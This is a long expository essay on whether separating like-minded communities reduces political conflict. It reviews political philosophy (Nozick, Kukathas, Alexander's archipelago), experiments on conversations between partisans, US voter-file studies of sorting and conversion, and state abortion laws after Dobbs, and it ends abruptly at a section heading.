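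Alexander writes that his united government, UniGov, does very little, but he gives it considerable powers. An atheist daughter in a conservative Christian community can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. If anyone coerces her to stay, UniGov burns the city. People who use one community's expensive schools and then leave to avoid its taxes may have to pay extra. He also imagines that everyone is extraordinarily patriotic about the archipelago as a whole, which is a large assumption about shared values.

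Even a bare right to leave raises moral questions. Nozick asked what should happen if a community paid for a man's education after he explicitly agreed to use his skills there, if he would be abandoning a family, or if the community wants to punish him for an offence. He also asked what people may take with them when they leave. A community that owns everything in common will hold that they may take nothing. If the common authority agrees, they leave penniless, but if it awards them a share, it imposes some private property on people who reject it.

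Children are the hardest case. Nozick thought they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but their parents may think it important that they never hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He left the problem unsolved. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference. A child's claim to be taught something is hard to derive from that principle.

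Alexander would require every child to attend a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them. He would also let each community decide how much outside information to admit, but the class takes priority if the two conflict, and UniGov has to decide what counts as an unbiased view of the world. Kukathas refuses to limit parents in this way. Baccarini and Perhat quote his admission that his order could include female genital mutilation and would leave children at the mercy of their groups.

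Someone also has to judge spillovers between communities. UniGov would stop a community whose carbon emissions threatened others, but other cases seem less clear. If strict Weston complained that Easton's Sunday shops harmed it by luring its teenagers away from church, Easton would call this ordinary freedom. Alexander designed his archipelago to escape arguments about indirect harm, but the two towns would still be having one.

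Kukathas (2001), in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, imagined two societies that both ban starting violence but differ on when outsiders may intervene in a group. In the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force against a group that hasn't attacked outsiders. People who escape from a group may find refuge elsewhere, but outsiders may not break in to look for captives, and some groups might even keep slaves. In the Union of Liberty, outsiders may intervene wherever people have lost their freedom without consenting. The Union therefore needs one official definition of freedom and a court with the final word, which the most powerful groups will probably try to control. Kukathas found neither society especially hospitable to liberty. Levy, in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, finds the same tension throughout liberal thought. Some liberals most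 fear the central state, while others most fear local, religious and customary authority.

American history gives some support to both fears. Somin notes that Congress obstructed exit by passing the Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850, which helped slaveholders recover people who had escaped to free states. He also credits federal intervention with a key role in abolishing slavery in 1865 and segregation in the 1960s. Whether a strong centre protects people who want to leave depends on who controls it, and nobody can escape its rules by moving between member communities.

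The common authority therefore cannot avoid imposing values. Even Kukathas's thin version requires toleration, and Baccarini and Perhat ask why a group that feels bound by conscience to stop sin everywhere should accept that. Nozick admitted that his framework would not satisfy such people, whom he called imperialistic utopians. But a single national law also overrides some people's values, so this objection alone is no reason to prefer one. Supporters of the framework can also have different reasons for accepting it. A missionary may support free exit because she sees no value in forced faith, and an atheist because he wants to be left alone.

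So separate communities under a common authority have fewer questions to agree on, but how many fewer depends on what divides them. Suppose two groups disagree about ten things: Sunday trading, alcohol, gambling, dress, nudity, public prayer, the ownership of farmland, what schools teach, who keeps the children when one parent leaves, and abortion. Separate communities could settle the first seven for themselves with modest effects on each other. Schooling and custody would fall to the common authority because they decide whether a child can ever leave. So would abortion, at least for those who believe it kills a person, since that person can't move to another community. If people care as much about these three questions as about the other seven combined, half of the conflict remains, and the two groups must contest it through the common authority.

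A stronger common layer also makes the proposal look more like an ordinary liberal state. Baccarini and Perhat make this objection to the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who would let people found illiberal communities but require an education that prepares the young to choose among societies and to leave safely. Otsuka concedes that this requirement may threaten the communities' survival. Baccarini and Perhat expect the communities' leaders to resist it, and argue that a central power would then have to enforce it. They ask how the result would differ from a liberal state that tolerates a wide range of associations.

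A liberal state can give a dissenting woman equal rights to education and divorce while she stays near her family and place of worship. An archipelago whose authority protects only the right to leave can offer her information, safe passage and perhaps some money, but she has to leave to benefit from them. Having to leave is a serious loss for someone who wants to keep her religion but change one of its rules. But a state that can grant her those rights can also force its own views on people like Parekh's schoolgirls. Nozick suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from one another, though he conceded that some common framework would still have to cover them all.

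## Experiments on talking with like-minded people and with opponents

People in separate communities talk mostly among themselves, whoever governs them. Hearing more from allies may affect them differently from hearing less from opponents, but these effects are hard to separate in everyday life because people choose their company. Researchers address this problem by arranging conversations themselves or by finding cases where something close to chance decided who met whom.

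### Like-minded groups

Since the 1960s, social psychologists have found that when members of a group already lean one way on a question, discussing it usually makes them lean further. They call this group polarization. For example, if six people rate a proposal at 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of ten, and after discussion three rate it 8 and three rate it 9, their average has risen from 7.5 to 8.5 and they differ less from each other. One common explanation is that members hear new arguments mostly for the side they already favour. Another is that people who think they are more environmentalist than average, for instance, discover that the rest of the group is just as environmentalist, and move further to stay ahead.

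Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, observed both changes among 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the gap between the two cities grew, while opinions within each group became more alike. This gap grew because people changed their opinions, unlike the gap between the invented towns of Easton and Weston.

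The shift also appeared in anonymous statements, which suggests that people weren't just saying what their group wanted to hear. But the study had only 63 participants, and because they all talked with people from their own city, it can't show whether mixed groups would have shifted less.

### Germany Talks

A much larger study, *How in-person conversations shape political polarization* (Fang, Heuser and Stötzer, 2025), compared conversations between allies with conversations between opponents. It studied the 2018 round of Germany Talks, a programme that the German newspaper Die Zeit started in 2017 to pair strangers with opposing politics for a private meeting. An earlier version, Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023), gives the method and figures in detail.

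People signed up by answering seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether Germany should have stricter border controls and whether city centres should be free of cars. An algorithm then looked for a partner within 20 kilometres whose answers differed from theirs on as many questions as possible. Far more left-leaning than right-leaning people signed up, so there were too few opponents for everyone, and 54% of participants got a partner who differed from them on three questions or fewer. Fang and colleagues counted these pairs as like-minded and the others as contrary-minded.

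The organizers put partners in touch only if both accepted the match after reading a short description of each other. People who went on to meet may have been friendlier or more curious than people who didn't, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Fang and colleagues therefore looked only at the person in each pair who accepted first, and compared the 969 whose partners also accepted with the 554 whose partners didn't. Everyone in both groups was willing to meet, and whether they got the chance depended on their partner.

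The partners' decisions weren't entirely random. They accepted women more often than men, and they were less willing to meet people who thought Donald Trump was good for the United States. Otherwise the two groups looked much alike, and adjusting for such differences changed the results little. About 13% of the pairs who accepted each other never met. Fang and colleagues left them in the treatment group, which probably makes the estimates slightly too small.

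The meetings took place in cafés, parks and homes without a moderator and lasted about 140 minutes on average. One week after the official date, the researchers surveyed everyone again. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in the comparison group differ from each other.

| Outcome | After a like-minded partner | After a contrary-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
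| Distance of own views from the middle of the scale | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Hostility to people with opposing views | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.28 |
| Belief that fellow Germans are trustworthy and caring | +0.13 (borderline) | +0.20 |

If hostility follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations would move a person of average hostility to about the 39th percentile. The hostility measure combined stereotypes, such as the belief that people with opposing views are badly informed or can't understand complicated matters, with willingness to have such a person around.

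Pairs were more likely to discuss a topic if they disagreed about it, and meetings between opponents ran longer than those between like-minded people, so avoiding politics doesn't explain why opponents became friendlier. Across all the meetings, 60% of participants thought the two partners' views had moved somewhat closer, but the survey found no such movement among those who had met opponents.

These results suggest that sorting could harden conflict in two ways. People who talk mostly with allies may become more extreme, and people who no longer meet opponents may keep prejudices that a meeting would have weakened. But talking with an ally did not clearly make anyone more hostile to the other side, so more extreme views need not bring more dislike. Most of the like-minded pairs in the German study were left-leaning, so it is weak evidence about conservatives. The conservatives from Colorado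 Springs did become more extreme, but only a few dozen took part.

### What people talk about

The German opponents had two hours to talk, and they may have come to like each other better because of what they discussed besides politics. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired American Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes. In their first experiment, 478 people described their idea of a perfect day to a supporter of the other party, but only some of them, chosen at random, were told their partner's party. Afterwards, those who knew rated ordinary voters of the other party 9 degrees warmer on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 than those who didn't.

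A second experiment, with 338 people, confirmed this and added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own parties, and others what they disliked about each other's. Neither topic measurably warmed people towards the other side, and those who had praised their own party felt less listened to. The pairs who criticized each other's parties talked longer and came away thinking that such conversations mattered more. In many of these pairs, people agreed with criticisms of their own party.

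But a divisive topic doesn't always spoil the effect. In *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, Rossiter and Carlson (2022) had Democrats and Republicans discuss the 2020 presidential election online for eight minutes. This was just after Joe Biden's inauguration, when 85% of the Republicans in the study said they felt like losers. People who talked became 6 points warmer towards the other side than people who spent the time alone writing a short essay on the same subject, and there was no clear difference between the parties. Perhaps Santoro and Broockman's questions pushed people to speak for their parties, whereas two people discussing an election or border controls may find something to agree on. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the second experiment had only about 85 people per topic.

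Surprise may matter more than the topic. People expect opponents to disagree with them, so they learn little when one does. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 1,983 American adults. The researchers used an AI chatbot as the conversation partner so that they could vary party and opinion separately. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen.

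Talking with an opponent who agreed with them narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 5.3 points more than talking with an ally who agreed. This was mainly because they warmed to the other party. An ally who disagreed narrowed the gap by 3.1 points more than one who agreed, mainly because people cooled towards their own party. An opponent who disagreed also seemed to narrow it, but this effect disappeared among participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position. People's own opinions on the issue hardly changed. Because every participant had a conversation, the figures don't show how much of the difference came from surprising conversations lowering hostility and how much from pleasant ones with an ally raising it.

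If surprise causes these effects, sorting reduces two sources of it. People in a sorted town meet fewer opponents who might turn out to agree with them about something. They also have fewer neighbours who support the same party but disagree with them on an important issue, because some of them will have moved away.

### People who would rather not talk

Most of these experiments drew people who were willing to talk to a stranger. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, 7,756 people completed the opening questionnaire and 478 had a conversation, although screening and technical problems explain part of the drop. In the Germany Talks sample, 67% had a university degree and 69% placed themselves left of centre. Only 7% favoured Alternative für Deutschland, the far-right party that had won 12.6% of the vote a year earlier.

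The people keenest to live apart from their opponents are probably the least likely to volunteer. If they rightly expect a quarrel, keeping them apart may spare everyone trouble. Blattner and Rasocha (2025), in *Breaking the Bubble*, tested this in Brazil by paying people to take part. (The cover gives January 2025, but the experiment ran from August 2025 to January 2026, so the year is evidently a slip.)

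Blattner and Rasocha recruited people through advertisements that didn't mention politics, then asked how much money each would want for a 30-minute political conversation with someone from the other side. The average answer was 45 reais, about twice as much as for the same conversation with an ally. Most participants (63%) expected a conversation with an opponent to be a hostile confrontation. The researchers offered nearly everyone 104 reais, about twice the daily minimum wage. They randomly assigned those who had asked for no more than the offer to either talk with an opponent on a video call or watch a short video.

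The conversations went much better than people had predicted. They reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own side and the other by about 0.4 standard deviations, or more than a quarter. The share of people who would rather give real money to a well-off household on their own side than to a poor one on the other also fell, from 11% to 4%.

The effect was more than twice as large among people whose initial hostility was above the median. If anything, they enjoyed their conversations less than others did, but they had expected far worse. Hostility also fell somewhat more among people who happened to get a more hostile partner. The most hostile participants' views on policy became slightly less extreme, which did not happen in Germany.

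Blattner and Rasocha use the term "segregation trap" for a pattern in which the most hostile people avoid their opponents because they expect the worst, and so never discover that they were wrong. Americans may behave similarly. Tripodi reports in *Bridging the divide* that supporters of both parties preferred to talk with their own side out of discomfort or distrust, although conversations across party lines brought unexpected benefits.

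The trap weakens one argument for letting people sort. If people move away from opponents because of a mistaken fear, their choice is poor evidence that living apart suits them better. But the Brazilian experiment can't show whether this applies to the people most determined to avoid opponents. About a quarter of participants (672 of 2,539) wanted more money than the researchers offered, so they had no conversation. A video of people describing their own talks with opponents did reduce hostility in this group in the short run.

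### Fading and failure

Most of the gains shrank or vanished whenever researchers checked again.

| Experiment | Effect straight after the conversation | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Broockman, perfect day | 9 degrees warmer | none after three months |
| Rossiter and Carlson, 2020 election | 6.2 points warmer | 4.5 points after three days |
| Kim and colleagues, agreeing opponent | gap in warmth 5.3 points smaller | none after a month or more |
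| Blattner and Rasocha, Brazil | gap in feelings 0.4 standard deviations smaller | weaker, but still present after three months |

The effects of the Brazilian conversations may have lasted better because the conversations were longer. Participants had to talk for at least half an hour to be paid, and more than 40% of those assigned to a conversation stayed for over an hour. The effect also persisted more among the people who had been most hostile. Afterwards, 81% of participants said they would like to meet their partner again. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, by contrast, people enjoyed the surprising conversations less than agreeable ones with an ally and were less keen to have more of them, so people may avoid the talks that reduced hostility.

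Contact with opponents can also fail to reduce hostility. In Germany, people who got on unusually well with a partner who disagreed with them showed about twice the average fall in hostility, but among those who got on unusually badly, hostility didn't fall or even rose. People who found the discussion less fruitful than average tended to become more extreme, while those who found it more fruitful became more moderate, which may explain why average views didn't move. These patterns don't prove that a bad meeting causes hostility, since hostile people may make meetings go badly.

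Only about 1% of participants in Germany Talks reported loud and heated disputes, but all participants had volunteered and could choose the place and the subject. Fang and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views on social media produced a backlash. They also cite research on contact between castes in India that found a fall in general trust. Contact with opponents can therefore take very different forms, and people in a mixed town experience both pleasant and unpleasant ones.

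Greater warmth toward opponents doesn't reliably change what people will do to win, either. Santoro and Broockman found no sign that participants became less willing to vote for a candidate of their own party who broke democratic norms. In Rossiter and Carlson's experiment, talking about the election didn't change how fairly people thought it had been run. The Brazilian conversations reduced support for some anti-democratic practices but had no effect on support for political violence.

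### From one conversation to years apart

These experiments add one conversation to people's lives, whereas sorting takes contacts away for years, so the effects may differ in size. Someone who loses one of four colleagues from the other side may hardly notice, but losing the last one could matter a good deal. In Brazil, people whose close friends came mostly from their own side were more hostile to the other side, but hostile people may also choose friends from their own side.

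The effects fade, but this doesn't show what years of living apart would do. If a conversation with an opponent works by correcting an exaggerated fear, a second or third may add little, but the fear could return when people have nobody to contradict it. Regular contact might then keep hostility down even if each meeting has only a brief effect. But if people merely leave a pleasant call in a good mood, losing such calls would matter little in the long run. The long-term effect of like-minded conversations is also unclear, because the German survey took place only a week later. It can't show whether years of agreement would keep making people more extreme or whether they would stop changing once they had heard all of each other's arguments. Neighbours may also influence each other's choice of party without ever discussing politics.

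Residents of an undivided town have to decide its rules together, unlike strangers on a video call. If fights over those rules make residents dislike each other, separating them could reduce their hostility even though it ends their conversations. An experiment that changes only who talks to whom can't detect that effect.

The experiments also don't measure *e*, the loss that people in the earlier worked example suffer from knowing that others live under a rule they reject. Feeling thermometers record what people think of their opponents. Someone can decide after a long talk that an opponent is intelligent and kind, and still want a court to strike down the law in that opponent's town.

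## Records of Americans who move, and of those who stay

Voter records offer some evidence of how people change over twenty years of living among political allies, which experiments can't arrange as they can a conversation between strangers. About thirty American states record each voter's party and address, so researchers can follow the same people through several moves and elections. They can see who settles among allies, who changes party after arriving, and how a place changes around the people who never leave.

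### The Big Sort

In *The Big Sort* (2008), the journalist Bill Bishop argued that like-minded Americans were clustering together and that this was tearing the country apart. Researchers usually take him to mean that people move to find neighbours who share their politics.

More Americans now live among supporters of their own party, but moving explains only a small part of the change. In *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025) followed more than 143 million registered voters in 29 states and Washington, D.C., between 2008 and 2020. Their main measure is the Democratic share, which is Democrats as a percentage of registered Democrats and Republicans in a place.

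In 2008, one voter in five lived in a county where the Democratic share was below 40.3% or above 79.8%. By 2018, 25.7% did. The researchers call such counties highly segregated, though a county that is 40% Democratic still has many voters from both parties. The standard deviation of the Democratic share across counties grew by 7.7% over those ten years. Segregation rose from each election to the next and at every scale, from congressional districts down to blocks with a few dozen residents, but each rise was small.

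The same pattern appears in states that don't register voters by party. Across all counties, the spread of presidential votes grew by 18.1% between 2008 and 2020, although it narrowed slightly after 2016.

### Where the change came from

A county can become more Democratic because Democrats move in, because young Democrats register as old Republicans die, or because Republicans switch parties. Brown and colleagues separated these sources with a formula. If a county starts with *D* Democrats and *R* Republicans, and one source changes those numbers by Δ*D* and Δ*R*, that source changes the Democratic share by about

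(*R*Δ*D* − *D*Δ*R*) / (*D* + *R*)².

In a hypothetical county with 600 Democrats and 400 Republicans, ten more Democrats moving in would raise the Democratic share by about 0.4 percentage points. If ten Republicans became Democrats instead, the share would rise by a full point, because each switch removes a Republican as well as adding a Democrat.

The table shows how much of the total change each source explains. The county figures cover 2008 to 2018, and the figures for census tracts (neighbourhoods of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people) cover 2012 to 2020.

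| Source of change | Counties trending Democratic | Counties trending Republican | Tracts trending Democratic | Tracts trending Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 12.0% | 14.1% | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| Young people registering, older voters dying | 46.9% | 17.6% | 39.5% | 15.2% |
| Other adults joining or leaving the rolls | 41.5% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 33.7% |
| Switches between the two parties | −5.5% | 39.6% | 0.4% | 23.2% |
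| Switches to or from independent | 5.2% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 4.6% |

In the counties that became more Democratic, generational turnover was the largest source of the change. Of the young people there who joined one of the two parties, 73.6% became Democrats, whereas 61.7% of all party members were Democrats at the start. Party switching worked slightly against the trend in these counties, so its figure is negative. In the counties that became more Republican, switching between the two parties mattered most, and nearly all of that effect came from white voters.

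These percentages describe changes in the Democratic share, and some of those changes made places more mixed, as about 38% of counties moved closer to the average. But the sources of change contributed in much the same proportions in counties that became more one-sided.

Moving matters more for tracts than for larger areas because a move across town can take someone into a different tract. The more relevant scale depends on the kind of conflict. The mix of a tract affects whom people meet at the school gate. For laws on abortion or guns, the mix of the whole state matters more, and a move across town doesn't change it.

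The method probably overstates the role of moving in one way and understates it in others. Brown and colleagues count anyone who both moves and changes party as a mover, even if the change of party had more effect on the totals. But they count a person who first registers at 30, after moving to a new city, as a new adult voter. The method also misses the delayed effects of earlier moves. If a Democratic couple moved to Denver in 1995 and their daughter registered as a Democrat there in 2013, the table counts her as generational turnover. In Harvard GSAS's *How Your Neighbors Shape Your Politics*, Jacob Brown, one of the researchers, likewise says only that short-term mobility can't explain the yearly increases, and adds that Americans are moving less and less.

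Bishop was therefore right that American places grew apart but, at least for this period, mostly wrong about why. Tiebout's model, in which people pick a town because its rules suit them, poorly describes how it happened.

### How much politics guides a move

Politics influences where people move, but weakly. Martin and Webster (2018), in *Does residential sorting explain geographic polarization?*, studied 1.4 million Florida voters who moved between 2008 and 2010, along with 50,000 Americans who crossed state lines. Compared with independents who had left similar precincts (small voting districts), Democrats in Florida moved to precincts about 2 percentage points less Republican, and Republicans moved to precincts about 2.6 points more Republican.

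When Martin and Webster controlled for the destination's housing and population, the difference for Democrats almost disappeared. Democrats seem to have chosen dense, walkable neighbourhoods, where many Democrats already lived. The difference for Republicans fell by only about half, so some Republicans may have valued having Republican neighbours for its own sake.

Martin and Webster simulated the effect of these small preferences over ten two-year rounds of moving in Florida. In each round, about 12% of voters moved, and nobody changed party. The program drew each mover's new precinct from the pattern in the real data, so Democrats and Republicans had the same slight bias towards their own side. Despite this bias, the most one-sided precincts became more mixed with every round. The bias would have to be about five times as strong to keep Florida as divided as it was in 2008.

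An invented example with two towns of equal size shows why. Suppose one town is 80% Democratic and the other is 80% Republican, and 56% of all movers choose the town where their own party dominates. The other 44% choose the opposite town, so after many rounds of moves each town's majority will have shrunk to 56%. The majorities would stay at 80% only if 80% of movers chose their own side. Moving for jobs, schools and cheaper rent mixes people faster than a mild political preference can separate them.

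This need not contradict Schelling's model, in which mild preferences produce sharp separation, because his model assumes that people move only when they dislike the mix of their neighbours. Most Floridians who moved had other reasons, and their moves kept undoing the sorting.

Martin and Webster conclude that places must influence their residents' politics, since something has to offset the mixing. That is plausible, but their simulated electorate never gains young voters or new citizens, as real cities do. Those voters may lean Democratic because of their age or background, whoever their neighbours are.

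A 2017 survey study by Jonathan Mummolo and Clayton Nall suggests why people act so little on their political tastes. Martin and Webster report that it found Democrats and Republicans want somewhat different neighbourhoods, but both want affordable homes, little crime and good schools. A family that insists on all three may have few places left to choose from when it looks for like-minded neighbours.

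Gimpel, Newton and Reeves (2025), in *Short-Haul Moves and the Political Geography of Partisanship*, found more sorting, even though they studied the moves that offer the least choice. They looked at people in nine states who moved within a single metropolitan area between 2012 and 2020. Such moves are common, but they can offer few places where the mover's party has a majority. In 2012, only nine of the nearly 200 ZIP codes in the San Francisco area had a Republican majority. A Republican in Noe Valley, where more than 90% of party members were Democrats, would have had to move over 30 miles to reach the nearest one.

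Even so, Gimpel and colleagues estimate that Democrats who moved ended up in places 1.4 to 2.2 points more Democratic than those they left, and that Republicans who moved ended up in places 1.6 to 2.7 points more Republican. Among people who stayed, the local mix shifted towards their own party by about half a point at most. They therefore call moving the primary driver of growing geographic polarization, a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with the decomposition.

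Part of the disagreement may arise because they recorded each voter's party in 2020, after the move. A Democrat who moved to a Republican suburb in 2013 and became a Republican in 2016 would look in the data like a Republican who chose a Republican suburb. The larger problem is that a mover's gain in like-minded neighbours doesn't show how much the places changed. In the same regressions, other things being equal, a 10-point difference between two people's old neighbourhoods shrank to 6 or 7 points between their new ones. So people who left one-sided places tended to move to more mixed ones, much as in the Florida simulation.

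Moves in opposite directions can largely cancel out, as they did in Philadelphia. In a typical postal district there, moves within the metropolitan area replaced about one resident in five over eight years. Yet these moves shifted the party balance by a percentage point or more in only a quarter of postal districts, and by less than one point in every congressional district. Many Democrats moved from the city to more conservative suburbs, which made the suburbs more politically mixed. Gimpel and colleagues are right that even short moves have a political pattern, but their results don't show that such moves are the main reason places have become more politically different from one another.

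### People who come to match their neighbours

If movers don't keep places divided, places may be changing the people who live in them. Martin and Webster found that movers were more likely to change party in the direction of their new neighbourhood's politics. But only 7.6% of those who moved within Florida changed their party registration, compared with 31.4% of those who crossed state lines. A Floridian who moves within the state can just update an address, while someone who arrives in a new state has to fill in a new form and choose a party again. Some of those changes probably updated a person's registration to match how they had already been voting.

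Cantoni and Pons (2022), in *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?*, addressed part of this problem by following people through up to six elections, before and after they changed states. When people moved to a state with a larger share of registered Democrats, their own likelihood of being registered as Democrats rose by about a third of the difference between the two states. For Republican registration, the equivalent figure was a little over a quarter. If states differed only because different kinds of people live in them, moving would not have changed anyone's registration.

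From such changes, Cantoni and Pons estimate that place explains 29% of the difference in Democratic registration between the fifteen most and fifteen least Democratic states, and 22% of the equivalent difference in Republican registration. The rest reflects the people themselves. Place includes everything that differs between states, such as campaigns, the party in power, the rules for primary elections and the neighbours. But place explained almost as much of the difference in party registration between counties in the same state, which share a governor and voting rules. Movers' Republican registration also kept adjusting for several elections after the move. Both findings suggest that friends, colleagues or other local influences gradually have an effect.

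People who were already drifting towards the Republicans were also slightly more likely to move to Republican states, so the same person can both sort and convert. The estimates become much less precise when Cantoni and Pons separate the choice between the two parties from the choice to join any party. Movers then close between 24% and 60% of the gap for Democrats, and between 15% and 68% for Republicans.

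Most residents of a place did not arrive recently, so a study of movers may miss slower effects on everyone else. Brown (2022), in *Partisan Conversion and Partisan Activation*, built a record of how many Democrats and Republicans lived near each American voter over a decade. His 2025 article *Partisan Conversion through Neighborhood Influence* argues that voters tend to adopt the party of the people around them. It also reports that residents judge the party mix of their immediate neighbourhood accurately and have more contact with neighbours from their own party. People on a mixed street may therefore have less contact with opponents than the street's party mix suggests.

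In Boston University's *You've Heard of Red States and Blue States*, Brown adds that people become more likely to donate to the locally dominant party. He also describes an "activating effect", in which committed Democrats participate more in politics when they live among other Democrats. Living in a one-sided place may therefore convert some dissenters and make the majority more active.

### Children who moved

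Children give a cleaner test because they rarely choose where to live. Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Childhood Environment on Political Behavior*, linked young voters to their parents' old addresses and compared those who had made the same move from one county to another at different ages. Of the 15.5 million young voters in the sample, 4.5 million had moved between counties exactly once.

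Some families move to a county where the share of locally raised young people who register as Republicans is 10 percentage points higher than in the county they left. For someone whose family moved at their birth, that difference was associated with about a 6.2-point higher chance of registering as a Republican. This figure includes both the effect of the place and differences between the families who choose it, since Republican parents are more likely to pick a Republican county.

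To separate the two, the researchers looked at people who were 20 when their parents moved. These people had already reached their first election, so the new county could not have affected how they registered for it, but they were still about 1.5 points more likely to have registered as Republicans. That difference must come from the families, and subtracting it leaves 4.7 points as the estimated effect of growing up in the more Republican county. For Democratic registration, the effect is 4.05 points.

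The subtraction works only if families who move to such a county with a toddler are no more Republican than those who move there with a teenager. They might be more Republican if strongly Republican parents hurry to move before their children start school. But the results held up when the researchers compared siblings, who had the same parents and made the same move at different ages. The effect came mostly from adolescence. A year in the new county between the ages of 13 and 19 had about four times the effect of an earlier year.

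Children thus took on a little under half of the difference between the two counties, though the effect faded somewhat after the first election. It was still large enough to matter for communities founded by like-minded people. The founders choose the community's values, but their children absorb some of those values by growing up there and may never have weighed the alternatives. Low dissent in the second generation is therefore weaker evidence that the rules suit people than low dissent among the founders.

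The researchers can't fully separate the influence of classmates from that of schools, local news or anything else that varies between counties. But they found that the influence on party came largely from conditions that differ within states. This influence was about as strong when they held constant a neighbourhood's effects on later earnings and education, so it doesn't seem to work by making young people richer or better educated.

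### One-sided places and hostility

Voter files don't record what people feel, so data on moving and conversion don't show whether people in one-sided places come to dislike the other party more. The results of Germany Talks suggest that losing contact with opponents could increase that dislike.

The simplest test, comparing counties, can mislead. Suppose that nationwide, Democrats rate Republicans at 20 on a feeling thermometer and Republicans rate Republicans at 80. The average rating of Republicans is then 50 in a county split evenly between the parties and 26 in a county that is 90% Democratic. The second county looks much more hostile to Republicans, although members of each party feel the same way in both counties. A fair test has to compare Democrats in one county with Democrats in the other.

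Even then, the Democrats may differ in other ways. In the study of segregation, Brown and colleagues compared the counties that were making the country more segregated. Counties trending Democratic averaged 7,381 people per square mile, and those trending Republican averaged 416. Residents of the Democratic-trending counties were also younger, more often university graduates and more than twice as likely to belong to a racial minority. Any of these differences could affect how people feel about the other party. Hostility could also come first, if the angriest partisans are the most likely to leave mixed counties or to be drawn to the local majority's party.

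A county's partisan mix is also a crude measure of whom its residents meet. A county with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may have a Democratic town at one end and Republican farms at the other. Brown and colleagues tracked this separation with an index that runs from 0, when every tract has the same mix as the county, to 1, when no Democrat shares a tract with a Republican. Between 2008 and 2018, the index rose in 71% of counties. If living apart increases hostility, a survey that compares whole counties could miss the effect, because Democrats and Republicans live mostly apart in some evenly split counties.

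According to Boston University, Jacob Brown and his collaborators code the hostility of location-tagged posts on X to check whether people in one-sided neighbourhoods are more hostile about politics than about other subjects. Comparing subjects allows for places where people are ruder in general. But few people post about politics with their location switched on, and those who do may be angrier than their neighbours. Brown presents the effect on hostility as an open question, though he thinks mixed places help people find local interests in common.

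A more convincing study would examine hostility using the same design as the research on children. If people who moved to a one-sided county at age 8 disliked the other party more than people who made the same move at 17, family background would be a less likely explanation. Until someone does this, a finding that one-sided counties are more hostile would fit several other explanations as well as it fits Bishop's fear.

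### What a party label leaves out

Party registration is a reasonable guide to how people vote, but a much poorer guide to the rules they want to live under. Two registered Democrats may disagree about abortion, gun ownership or religious schools. If Democrats move to a Democratic state for its jobs and then find its drug laws too lax, partisan segregation rises, and so does the number of people living under laws they dislike.

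People can also change their party registration without changing their values. Many white Southerners stayed registered as Democrats for decades after the party began to move away from them, then re-registered as Republicans. Some recent switches may be similar. The Republican share grew in several old Democratic strongholds, including the coal country of Kentucky, West Virginia and Pennsylvania. A retired miner who switched in 2014 might have voted Republican for president since 2000. The decomposition would count him toward a widening divide in 2014, even if his opinions hadn't changed since he was 30.

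People sometimes also have practical reasons to register with a party. Where one party always wins the general election and only its members may vote in its primary, joining that party is the only way to have a say in who governs. A Republican in a county that Democrats always win may register as a Democrat for that reason alone. Cantoni and Pons checked for this by looking only at moves between states with the same kind of primary, and found that the changes in registration were only slightly smaller. But even when the rules are the same, a newcomer can have this motive if a different party dominates the new state.

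These comparisons use the Democratic share, which leaves out voters who belong to neither major party. In the states with party registration, those voters grew from 25.9% of registered voters in 2008 to 30.6% in 2018. A county could look more polarized because its moderates had left both parties, even if its residents' views hadn't changed.

Registration is also a public record in the United States, so a conservative shopkeeper in a liberal town may register as a Democrat, or with no party, to hide her views from customers. In the data she looks like a convert or a moderate, and her town looks a little more united than it is.

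## Divisive moral laws left to the states

State laws are a more direct test than party registration of whether people live under rules they accept. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had stopped states from banning abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. Each state could then write its own abortion law. This was devolution, so the rules could change without anyone having to move.

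### Abortion law after Dobbs

By March 2026, 13 states with 23% of the population had banned nearly all abortions, according to *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026). Another eight states, with 17% of the population, had set limits at 20 weeks of pregnancy or earlier. In the other 29 states and Washington, D.C., the law was at least as permissive as before *Dobbs*.

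People are still fighting over abortion inside many states. Missouri's voters legalized it in 2024, then had to vote again in 2026, when they rejected a proposal to restore the ban. *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that the proposal also banned transgender treatment for minors, a pairing opponents called misleading. *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026) reports that on the same day in November, Virginia and Nevada voted to protect abortion in their constitutions, while Idaho voted to keep its ban. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints gave $1 million to the campaign against the Idaho measure.

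### Patients and pills

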